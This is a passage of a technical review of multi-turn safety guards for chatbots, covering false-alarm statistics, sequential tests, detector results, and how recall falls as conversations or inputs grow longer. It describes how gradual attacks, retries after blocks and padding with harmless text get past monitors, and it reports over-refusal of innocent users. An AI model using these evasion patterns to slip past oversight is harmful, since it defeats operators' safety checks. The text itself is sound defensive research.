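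Training had two stages. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned from the labels whether to pass or block each reply. In the second, reinforcement learning adjusted its decisions with the following rewards and penalties:

| Situation | Pass the reply | Block the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, before $t^*$ | Reward | Penalty, which can shrink as $t^*$ approaches |
| Attack, at $t^*$ | Penalty | Reward |
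| Innocent conversation | Reward | Penalty |

The next table shows results on the test conversations. The first three columns of figures are shares of attacks, and the last is the false positive rate for conversations.

| Guard | Blocked at $t^*$ | Blocked earlier | Missed | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
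| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without turn labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them at exactly the harm-enabling turn. Reinforcement learning raised the share blocked early by 13 points and the share blocked at the harm-enabling turn by only 7, so most of the improvement came from acting sooner, although Shen and colleagues attribute it to more accurate timing. The scores imply that the average early block came 46% of the way to the harm-enabling turn. If that turn was the fifth, TurnGate typically stopped the conversation at the second or third.

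It is less clear how much reading the replies helped, because all the trained guards in the comparison read them. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it received the replies (79%), but it was also given different instructions. It was told to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, whereas the version in the table judged where all the user's requests were leading.

The 16.6% false positive rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the innocent conversations were designed to resemble attacks. Versions of TurnGate trained and tested on the same subject blocked 2.6% of the innocent conversations in chemistry and 7.1% in cybersecurity. But a version trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry blocked 26.1% of the innocent conversations and missed 41.2% of the attacks.

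The team acknowledges that TurnGate may also have learned patterns specific to the automated attacker. In a live test, the same attacker could go back and try another route after each block. It achieved 26% of its goals after one round of five attempts and almost 68% after five rounds. An operator who ends a conversation but lets the user start again can expect much less protection than the 82.3% suggests.

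### Repeated checks produce repeated chances of a false alarm

A guard that checks every turn has many opportunities to stop an innocent user. If each turn has a false positive rate $f$ and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a guard wrongly flags 2% of innocent turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of innocent 20-turn conversations at least once. To keep that share at 1%, it could flag only about one innocent turn in 2,000.

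False alarms tend to fall on the same conversations because the turns in a real conversation aren't independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses on one turn will probably mention them on the next, and a guard that rereads the history scores much of the same text again. Suppose 5% of innocent conversations concern a sensitive subject and have a 30% chance of a false alarm on each turn, while the other 95% have a chance of about 0.5%. The overall rate is still 2% per turn.

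| Innocent conversations flagged at least once | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turns independent | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| False alarms concentrated on sensitive subjects | 2% | 7% | 10% | 15% |

The second row looks better, but by turn 20 the guard has flagged nearly every conversation on the sensitive subject and only 10% of the others. An average false positive rate doesn't show this difference.

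Dependence also makes a guard's false positive rate harder to measure. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied monitors that look for groups of accounts trying to copy a model. One test produced no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic. If the samples were independent, this would suggest a false positive rate below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, so the result rules out only rates above about 12%. A tester who counts every turn of a few long conversations as independent evidence would also overstate how precisely the test measures the false positive rate.

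### Limiting false alarms over a whole conversation

An operator can avoid assuming that turns are independent by setting the threshold on complete conversations. In a simple method described in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), the operator collects innocent conversations, records the highest harm score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. The maximums already reflect any dependence between turns.

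If $k$ of the $n$ innocent conversations would trigger an alarm, the method requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of any false alarm in a conversation. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. With 99, it may flag none. The added 1 allows for the small sample, and the limit then holds on average over possible samples. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

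Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a sequential test, which weighs the evidence again after each step and can stop at any time. They designed it to find AI agents' runs that are going to fail, but the same method can compare attacks with innocent conversations. The test computes how much more likely the scores so far are in an attack:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{attack}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{p_{\text{innocent}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}$$

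Each probability covers the whole sequence of scores, so the turns don't have to be independent. In an innocent conversation, $M_t$ starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

$$\Pr(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any turn}) \le \alpha$$

An alarm level of 100 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%, however long the conversation lasts. CUSUM has no such limit, because its chance of a false alarm grows with each turn.

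The guarantee requires the exact probabilities, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from examples. They then record the highest ratio in each run from a separate set of successful runs and use these values to set the alarm level, much as Schirmer and colleagues do with raw scores. The method needs at least 299 such runs to give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

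Schirmer and colleagues compared the sequential test with the simple threshold on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, using scores from Llama Guard. Both methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits, but both caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. One version of the sequential test caught the highest proportion. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after a smaller share of the conversation, but this doesn't show whether they came before the first harmful reply.

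The "safe" conversations in that test were also mostly failed attacks, because the labels record whether each attempt succeeded. The false alarm rates are therefore weak evidence of how often innocent users would be flagged. The mathematical limit on false alarms holds only on average, and only for the kind of conversation used to set the threshold. An operator could meet a 1% limit overall while flagging most conversations with clinicians, if those conversations make up a small enough share of the traffic.

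### When almost every alarm is wrong

In the harassment example, most alarms were wrong even though nearly 1% of conversations were harmful. Gradual attacks may be much rarer. Corll considers a detector with 90.8% recall and a 1.20% false positive rate specific enough for production use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. This base rate is an assumption, since the true figure depends on the service and is hard to measure. In a million conversations, the detector would give:

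| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | about 91 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | about 12,000 |

Only about 0.75% of the alarms would be for real attacks. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 1,000 hours to check them all. The figure of 91 is also optimistic, because Corll's attacks were mostly synthetic.

With the same detector, half the alarms would be right if about one conversation in 77 were an attack. To get the same result at the assumed rate of one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 33,000 independent innocent conversations without a false alarm. Corll's test had 10,066, which was enough to measure a rate near 1% but not one this low.

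### Who gets stopped

False alarms mainly affect people whose work or studies resemble the early stages of an attack. Corll's 121 false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI models can do. Novelists are at risk because their characters may make the same claims of authority as an attacker.

Guards can also block students' innocent questions. One innocent conversation in Shen and colleagues' test is about the sociology of drug trafficking, including family networks and gaps in border enforcement. Qwen3Guard blocked it at turn 1, and two monitors based on GPT-5.2 blocked it at turns 2 and 3. TurnGate let it continue. The team chose this example to illustrate TurnGate's strengths, but it also shows that guards can differ in when, or whether, they block the same harmless conversation.

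OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that while the company adjusts its monitors, they may affect developers and security professionals. The company offers a trusted-access programme so that these users can keep working. Such programmes may help established companies more than independent researchers or students, who could find it harder to prove why they need access.

A refusal can also hurt someone who needs help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models refused requests about suicide and self-harm more compassionately than other harmful requests, but around 40% of those refusals still took a negative stance towards the user. *HRGuard* measures this risk by using separate tests for people who want help manipulating others and for victims of manipulation. A safeguard that blocks both groups may look effective against attackers while cutting off support for victims.

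### Responses short of blocking

Whether a false alarm does much damage depends on what follows it. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is right, $H$ the harm that a response would prevent in an attack, and $C$ its cost to an innocent user. The response is worthwhile if

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

When $q$ is 0.75%, the harm prevented must be at least 132 times the harm done to an innocent user. An extra automatic check could easily meet this standard, but suspending an account might not.

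Closer checking disrupts innocent users the least, because they may notice only a short delay. Yan and colleagues, for example, run simulations in doubtful cases. But the second check has to supply new evidence, because if it relies on the same signs as the first, it will confirm many of the same false alarms.

A safer reply lets the conversation continue. *TRACE* weighs two explanations of the user's intent before choosing how to respond. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending some suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, instead of refusing them. A wrongly flagged security engineer would still get an answer, though it might not be good enough for the job.

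Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested a wider range of responses. Their monitor, TrajSafe, reads the conversation before the target model replies. It can do nothing, or it can privately instruct the target to ask about the user's purpose, limit the content of its reply, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse. Training rewards the monitor for staying silent in innocent conversations and for stepping in only once or twice in harmful ones.

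The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 132 harmful and 146 innocent scenarios. When one of the ordinary guards raised an alarm, the target received a warning instead of a block.

| Safeguard | Harmful scenarios with a harmful reply | Innocent scenarios with a refusal | Innocent turns with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts and replies | 53% | 23% | 9% |
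| gpt-oss-safeguard, prompts only | 30% | 55% | 23% |
| Untrained monitor with graded responses | 55% | 34% | 94% |
| TrajSafe before reinforcement learning | 41% | 15% | 23% |
| TrajSafe | 10% | 12% | 5% |

TrajSafe prevented most of the harmful replies and added only four refusals across the 146 innocent scenarios, compared with the unprotected model. The untrained monitor also had a range of responses but intervened on almost every turn, so the range wasn't enough by itself. The study doesn't include an equally trained monitor that can only pass or refuse, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the milder responses.

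WildGuard classified the replies as harmful or harmless, which may make TrajSafe look better than it is. Feng and colleagues found that a refusal sentence can lead WildGuard to label a harmful reply harmless, and TrajSafe's instructions may produce such sentences. The other guards' warnings could have the same effect, so the comparison between safeguards is probably more reliable than the 10% figure.

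TrajSafe's mistakes suggest that it could also hinder clinicians. On exam questions, it sometimes treated a fictional patient as a real consultation and had the target model recommend a specialist instead of answering. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but the errors were concentrated in law and medicine.

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they are slow. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company may temporarily limit access to its most capable cybersecurity models while it reviews suspicious activity. This prevents further harmful replies during the review, but an innocent user may lose hours of work. A stranger may also read the user's private conversation as part of the review. Shen and colleagues recommend limiting who can see conversations and how long the operator keeps them, and letting users appeal.

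Blocking gives the strongest protection at that moment and does the most damage when the guard is wrong. It makes the most sense when the reply itself contains the missing piece, because the operator has direct evidence of harm and doesn't have to guess what the user will ask next.

### Acting early or waiting

One argument for acting early is that the harm-enabling turn is hard to identify in advance. Shen and colleagues point out that it depends on what the attacker already knows and on which model judges the conversation. A chemist may need only one detail, while a beginner may need five. An attacker can also take partial help and find the rest elsewhere. If the guard waits for the last missing piece and fails to catch it, the operator can't take the reply back.

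TurnGate's results partly support this view. After reinforcement learning, it blocked more attacks early and missed less than half as many as before, while the share of innocent conversations blocked rose only from 16.0% to 16.6%. But the guard trained without turn labels acted earlier still and blocked 39.1% of innocent conversations.

The case for waiting is that early turns often contain little evidence. HoneyRoute flagged only six of 14 attacks before the final request, and PsychoPass's predictions from the first two turns were only slightly better than guessing. An innocent user may also write exactly what an attacker would write. Khilar uses a standard argument to show what follows. If a share $\pi$ of innocent conversations is indistinguishable from an attack so far, a guard that flags a share $r$ of such attacks must also flag the same share of those innocent conversations. Its overall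 false positive rate $\alpha$ is then at least $\pi r$, so

$$r \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If 1% of innocent conversations look like the attack at turn 2 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier can catch at most 10% of such attacks at that turn. A better classifier can't exceed this limit without other information. By turn 4, the attacks may differ enough from innocent conversations for the classifier to catch many more.

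According to Khilar, the best sequential test needs an average of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ independent observations, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm limit and $D$ is the average evidence per observation, measured in log-odds. If each attack turn adds 1 to the log-odds, a 1% false alarm limit requires about five turns. A limit of one in 11,000, which would make about half the alarms right in the base-rate example, requires about nine turns, and many gradual attacks are over by then.

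An operator who can't wait nine turns can respond to weaker evidence in ways that disrupt innocent users less than stopping the conversation. Asking about the user's purpose in the gray zone would only briefly interrupt a bank trainer, though an attacker could lie. The guard can then keep checking the target's replies before they are released, and block the one that would complete the instructions.

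## Do detectors get worse as a conversation grows longer?

In a long conversation, the target model may become more likely to give harmful answers, or the detector may become worse at recognising them. Most published work on safety "degradation" in long conversations is about the target model.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in distress, acknowledges that the company's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The statement also acknowledges that classifiers sometimes fail to block content because they underestimate its severity, but doesn't connect this to conversation length. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context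 in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

Research papers use the word the same way. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly a chatbot endorsed a simulated user's unsupported beliefs in 27 conversations of 12 turns each. The study did not include a detector.

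When a target model becomes more likely to give harmful replies as a conversation grows longer, an operator can easily mistake this for the guard getting worse. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful replies at every turn. If the target gives a harmful reply in 5% of attacks at turn 1 and in 50% at turn 20, the share of attacks that get past both rises from 1% to 10%, although the guard hasn't changed.

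### What a clean test needs

A guard that reads only the current message gives that message the same score at turn 1 and turn 50. A longer conversation can make it less accurate only if the messages themselves change, so the question matters mainly for detectors that read the history.

To test whether a detector gets worse as a conversation grows longer, a researcher can place the same harmful message after different numbers of innocent turns. An ordinary escalating attack can't isolate the effect of length, because its later messages are also more explicit. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a similar test set, made by inserting harmful content near the beginning, middle or end of long harmless texts, including multi-turn conversations.

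The test also needs innocent conversations of each length. Suppose a guard has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate at turn 1, and 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate at turn 30. Its $d'$, the distance between the scores of attacks and innocent cases, is 2.5 at turn 1 and 2.6 at turn 30. The guard therefore separates the two groups as well as before, but it flags a smaller share of each. A lower threshold for long conversations would restore its recall.

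Experiments should also control separately for the number of turns and the amount of text. Ten turns of 100 tokens and two turns of 500 both give the network 1,000 tokens, but only the first has many changes of speaker.

### Conversations 101 messages deep

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in much longer conversations than most studies use. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims, one concerning specialised medical advice and the other weapon construction. Depth counts individual messages after the opening prompt, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies from the tested model.

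In the short version, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step down to depth 11. This produced a tree with 2,048 paths, and the researchers built ten trees for each model and aim. In the long version, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations to depth 101 for each model and aim. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

| Target model | Aim | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
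|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies falls mostly early in the conversation. Averaged over the six rows, it drops by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 points over the next 45 replies. The first-reply figures for the short version are rough because each rests on only 20 replies, two per tree, but the drop that follows is far too large for that to explain.

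The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply. That reply stays in the history and may make the next unsafe reply more likely. The table therefore gives the share of replies that are safe at each depth, not the share of conversations that have stayed safe up to that depth.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that the number of turns causes the decline. The user's repeated requests, the target's earlier concessions and the amount of text all grow together, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

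#### A judge that may change with length

The study uses the same judge throughout, but that judge can still score long and short conversations differently. Salmani and Lewis warn that an increasingly adversarial history may influence Llama Guard 4 when it scores a full conversation. They mention comparing scores with and without the history as an initial check, but give no figures.

The table overstates the target's decline if a hostile history makes the judge label some acceptable late replies unsafe, and understates it if long text makes the judge miss harm. Conversation length may affect this guard's accuracy, because Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 with the full conversation than with the last five turns in the test by Albrethsen and colleagues.

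Llama Guard 4 also labelled the simulated user's messages. It classified a growing share of them as safe as the conversations went on, and after a depth of 30 to 40 that share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. The target's replies became less safe over the same period. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the target responds to the accumulated history, since the latest message alone would have led to safer replies.

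They also note that a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The detection curve would then fall for a guard that reads only user messages. There are at least three possible reasons for the fall: the messages may have become less harmful, they may have become less explicit, or Llama Guard 4 may have missed more of the harmful ones. Scoring each late message again without its history would show whether the history changes the guard's verdict. People would still have to judge whether the message was harmful.

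### No gradual erosion in ADVERSA

*ADVERSA* found a different pattern in newer commercial models. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to pursue each of five harmful aims against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the other 11, the scores varied at first, then settled at or near a refusal by rounds 6 to 10.

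In these conversations, the attacker pursued the harmful aim from the start, and its training examples were all single-turn attacks. The conversations therefore weren't gradual escalation attacks in the usual sense. Each one stopped at the first success, so the later averages cover only the models and aims for which the attacker had not yet succeeded. This alone would lower the average score after round 2, although the conversations that continued also moved towards refusal.

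The sample is very small, with one conversation for each model and aim. The four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. Even if one in five of the longer conversations normally ended in a late success, 11 such conversations would include none about 9% of the time. The author had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford to run them.

*ADVERSA* is more informative about its judges. The three target models also served as judges, scoring every reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help), and the median was the final score. All three agreed on the four successful attacks. They disagreed mostly over whether a reply was a hard refusal or a softer one, and in several rounds relying on a single judge would have given the wrong verdict.

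Each judge read only the latest reply, so the growing history couldn't affect its scores as it might with Llama Guard 4 in the 101-message conversations. But such a judge can't recognise harmful instructions spread over several replies. Each model also judged its own replies, and the sample was too small to measure any resulting bias.

The attacker also changed as conversations grew longer. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, it began to drift from its goal after about 15 rounds and copied the target's polite, cooperative tone. The author shortened the test to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to do this. Similar drift may explain why the simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's study wrote more messages that Llama Guard 4 classified as safe. A tester who saw only the falling flag rate might conclude that the guard had become less accurate, even if the rate fell because the attacker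 had partly stopped attacking.

### Opposite trends in a medical test

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) show that more turns can make one target less safe and another safer. They started with 466 risky questions that patients might ask, in five categories such as misdiagnosis and health misinformation. An attacking model then wrote three follow-up messages in response to the target's answers. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply using only the current exchange.

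The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Turn | GPT-4.1-mini, fixed follow-ups | GPT-4.1-mini, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 34.8% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 77.7% | 28.3% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 77.5% | 10.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 78.8% | 4.1% | 33.7% |

Against the GPT-4o-mini attacker, the two targets were about equally safe at turn 1 but differed by a factor of 19 at turn 4. Claude named the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and in 38.8% at turn 4. Its replies seem to be safer partly because it recognises the repeated pressure. For GPT-4.1-mini, nearly all the decline in safety came at turn 2, so it looks more like a sudden drop after the first pushback than a steady decline as the conversation grew longer.

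GPT-4o-mini was both the attacker and the judge in these two comparisons, so it may have judged its own attacks leniently. Neither target had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a real medical service would normally provide.

#### When the attacker refuses

The last column of the table is unreliable after turn 2. Claude refused to write the attack in 7.9% of conversations at turn 2, 32.2% at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4. The program didn't detect these refusals and sent each one to the target as if it were the next user message. Sheoran and Hao therefore treat only the turn 2 result as valid, although it also includes some refusals.

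If every reply to a refusal was safe, the unsafe share among the real attacks at turn 4 would be 73% instead of 34%. The 73% is an upper estimate, because some of those replies may have been unsafe.

*ADVERSA* handled the problem better by recording refusals and skipping the round. Gemini missed three rounds, but its five conversations lasted about 41 rounds in total, so the loss was smaller than the paper's "10 possible turns" suggests.

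Refusals by the attacker can distort tests of detectors in the same way. A guard would be right not to flag a message in which the attacker declines to attack. If the tester counts that message as a missed attack, the guard's recall will appear to fall at each turn where refusals become more common.

#### The classifier lost track of the category

Sheoran and Hao also tested a detector directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each user message along with all the earlier turns, and instructed it to put the message into one of the five harmful categories or label it harmless. The table shows its verdicts on the attacks.

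| Verdict | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| Harmful, but wrong category | 3.7% | 30.5% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| Harmless | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

The paper calls this a severe loss of accuracy. But if any harmful category counts as an alarm, the classifier's recall was 99% at turn 1 and 98.5% at turn 4. In two thirds of the category errors, the classifier chose unlicensed medical practice. Some of these may not be real errors, because every message was labeled with the category of the opening question, even though later messages increasingly resembled requests for prescriptions.

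The classifier was still useful when it chose the wrong category. Each alarm added a warning to the user's message before it reached the target, and the share of unsafe replies at turn 4 fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. A wrong label would matter more in a service that handles each category differently, for example by sending self-harm cases to one team and fraud to another.

High recall at turn 4 doesn't show that the classifier could detect a gradual attack. The risky question comes at turn 1 and remains in the history, so the classifier could keep flagging the conversation because of that question. It also flagged 45 of 100 harmless single questions. The test included no harmless four-turn conversations, so it can't rule out that the classifier becomes more likely to flag everything as conversations grow longer, which would produce the same steady recall.

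Small changes between turns are uncertain as well. The classifier missed 5.4% of the opening questions in a separate single-turn test and 0.9% of them here. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is almost as large as the rise in misses between turns 1 and 2.

### Guards on long inputs

Tests that surround harmful content with harmless text give clearer evidence that detectors get worse. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards this way and found that recall fell by more than 50% on average. The table shows the average recall of six guards with three kinds of filler. Lengths are in thousands of tokens.

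| Filler | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 59.3% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 63.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

The decline was largest when the filler was conversation, the type of filler closest to what a chatbot's guard reads. More than half of that decline occurred by 2,000 tokens, which a chat with detailed answers can reach in a few turns.

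*LongGuard* attributes the loss to the harmful text's share of the input, not to the total length. This is the dilution problem that GradSafe had with longer windows. If a user writes a 30-token request after ten turns of 430 tokens each, the request makes up 0.7% of the text. But in a gradual attack, the earlier turns concern the same subject and may contain evidence of the user's aim, so the loss could be smaller than in the table.

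The guards keep some information about the harmful text. *LongGuard* traced the problem to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that retrieve relevant material from elsewhere in the text. Two corrections that needed no retraining raised F1 with conversation filler from 47% to 59% and 71%.

#### A shift towards "safe"

Extra text can also make a guard less likely to flag anything. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts of five guards with and without them. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4's verdict changed most often, in 24% of cases.

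The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 innocent questions, and false positives fell because most of these changes were corrections. The harmless text seems to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe" regardless of the question. Lowering the threshold might therefore recover part of the lost recall, as in the example with 80% and 60% recall.

In this study, one passage impaired the guards nearly as much as ten, whereas recall in *LongGuard* kept falling as the text grew. The format may explain the difference. A standard template separated the documents from the user's question, and the guards were instructed to judge only the last message, so they may have found the question more easily than guards that had to search a long text for something harmful.

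When the guards judged the target's replies instead of the questions, the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts, and Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed the least among the three Llama Guards. A guard's sensitivity to extra text therefore depends on whether it judges questions or replies. This is somewhat reassuring about the 101-message study, which used Llama Guard 4 on replies, although a few encyclopedia passages are a much milder disturbance than 50 hostile turns.

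#### Causes other than dilution

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, identifies three reasons why a detector that compares a text with stored examples fails on long prompts. A language model's activations change as a text gets longer, even if its meaning stays the same, so a long text may no longer resemble the short examples. One of the encoders reads only the first 256 tokens. The detector also represents a whole document by the activations at its last token, which dilutes the signal.

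The activation-based version had an AUROC of 0.554 on long prompts, close to guessing. Its AUROC rose to 0.828 when it used separate sets of examples for short and long texts and read activations at several points instead of only the last. The detector needed no new training, so much of the weakness came from how it used the activations.

### Google DeepMind's probes

The most detailed test of detectors on long inputs is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations.

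The long test prompts contained code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team built the attack prompts similarly, but added a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. A separate test used synthetic conversations that escalated over several turns to an openly malicious request.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | Long innocent prompts flagged | Innocent conversations flagged |
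|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
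| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

The first probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 30 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score −1. In a 60-token prompt the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 an innocent prompt would get. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but even a small weight on each of the nearly 900,000 other tokens adds up.

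Taking only the highest-scoring tokens removes this problem but causes more false alarms on long texts, because a longer text has more tokens that might score high by chance. This detector missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long innocent prompts, compared with 1.9% of short harmless prompts unrelated to security.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for their further tests. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as the score. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the result for a window ending at token $t$ is

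$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

When a probe scores a conversation in windows, the surrounding text doesn't affect the score of a window inside the harmful request, and a single odd token can't raise the score as much as it could alone. The probe that did this missed only 3% of the long attacks. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute.

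The two larger Gemini models, used as prompted classifiers, missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. Flash Lite missed far more long attacks than short ones, so long inputs aren't equally difficult for every language model. However, the short and long tests used different harmful requests, so small differences between their results are hard to interpret.

The window-based probe missed 26% of the escalating conversations, compared with 3% of the requests hidden in long code. Length can't explain this gap, because the same probe did well on the longest inputs, which were far longer than the rest. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully solve the problem of multi-turn attacks, even though most of the probes were trained on data that included such conversations.

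The false positive rates for innocent conversations are imprecise because, judging by the percentages, the test included only 61 of them. A rate of 11.5% means that seven were wrongly flagged. The probes also read only the model's input, and the team left monitoring its replies for future work.

### From long prompts to long conversations

None of the detector tests described here placed the same final request at different depths of an escalating conversation. A 900,000-token prompt full of code can't show how a detector performs after 50 exchanges, because a conversation adds changes of speaker, refusals and references to earlier answers, and each turn can give the detector new evidence. *LongGuard*'s conversation filler comes closer, but it surrounds a harmful passage with harmless text and doesn't build up an attack over several turns.

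Apart from dilution, a detector can also get worse as a conversation grows because it reads only part of the conversation. Hu and colleagues' hierarchical model, for example, cannot use any clue that is more than 24 messages old, even if it handles plain requests as well at turn 20 as at turn 5.

An operator could run much of the missing test without a target model or a live attacker. The operator would take recorded innocent conversations and insert the same ambiguous requests, explicit requests and harmless questions on the same subjects after 1, 5, 20 and 50 turns. Scoring each version with the full history, with a short window and with the message alone would show whether the detector loses accuracy as the conversation grows and whether the extra text is responsible. To cover gradual attacks, the operator would repeat the test with a clue to the user's aim in an early turn, adding more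 innocent turns between the clue and the final request each time.

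## Do detectors get worse over months as attacks change?

If developers never update a guard, it will give the same message the same score a year later, but its recall can fall because attackers change what they send. Statisticians call this distribution shift, which means the inputs a classifier receives in use no longer resemble the ones it was trained on.

Let $w_k$ be the share of current attacks that belong to kind $k$, and $m_k$ the share of that kind that the guard misses. Then

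$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

Suppose a guard misses 1% of the attacks it was trained to recognise and 40% of a newer kind. When the newer kind makes up a tenth of all attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, although the guard is no worse at detecting either kind. Innocent use can also change, which affects the false positive rate.

### Changes in the target model

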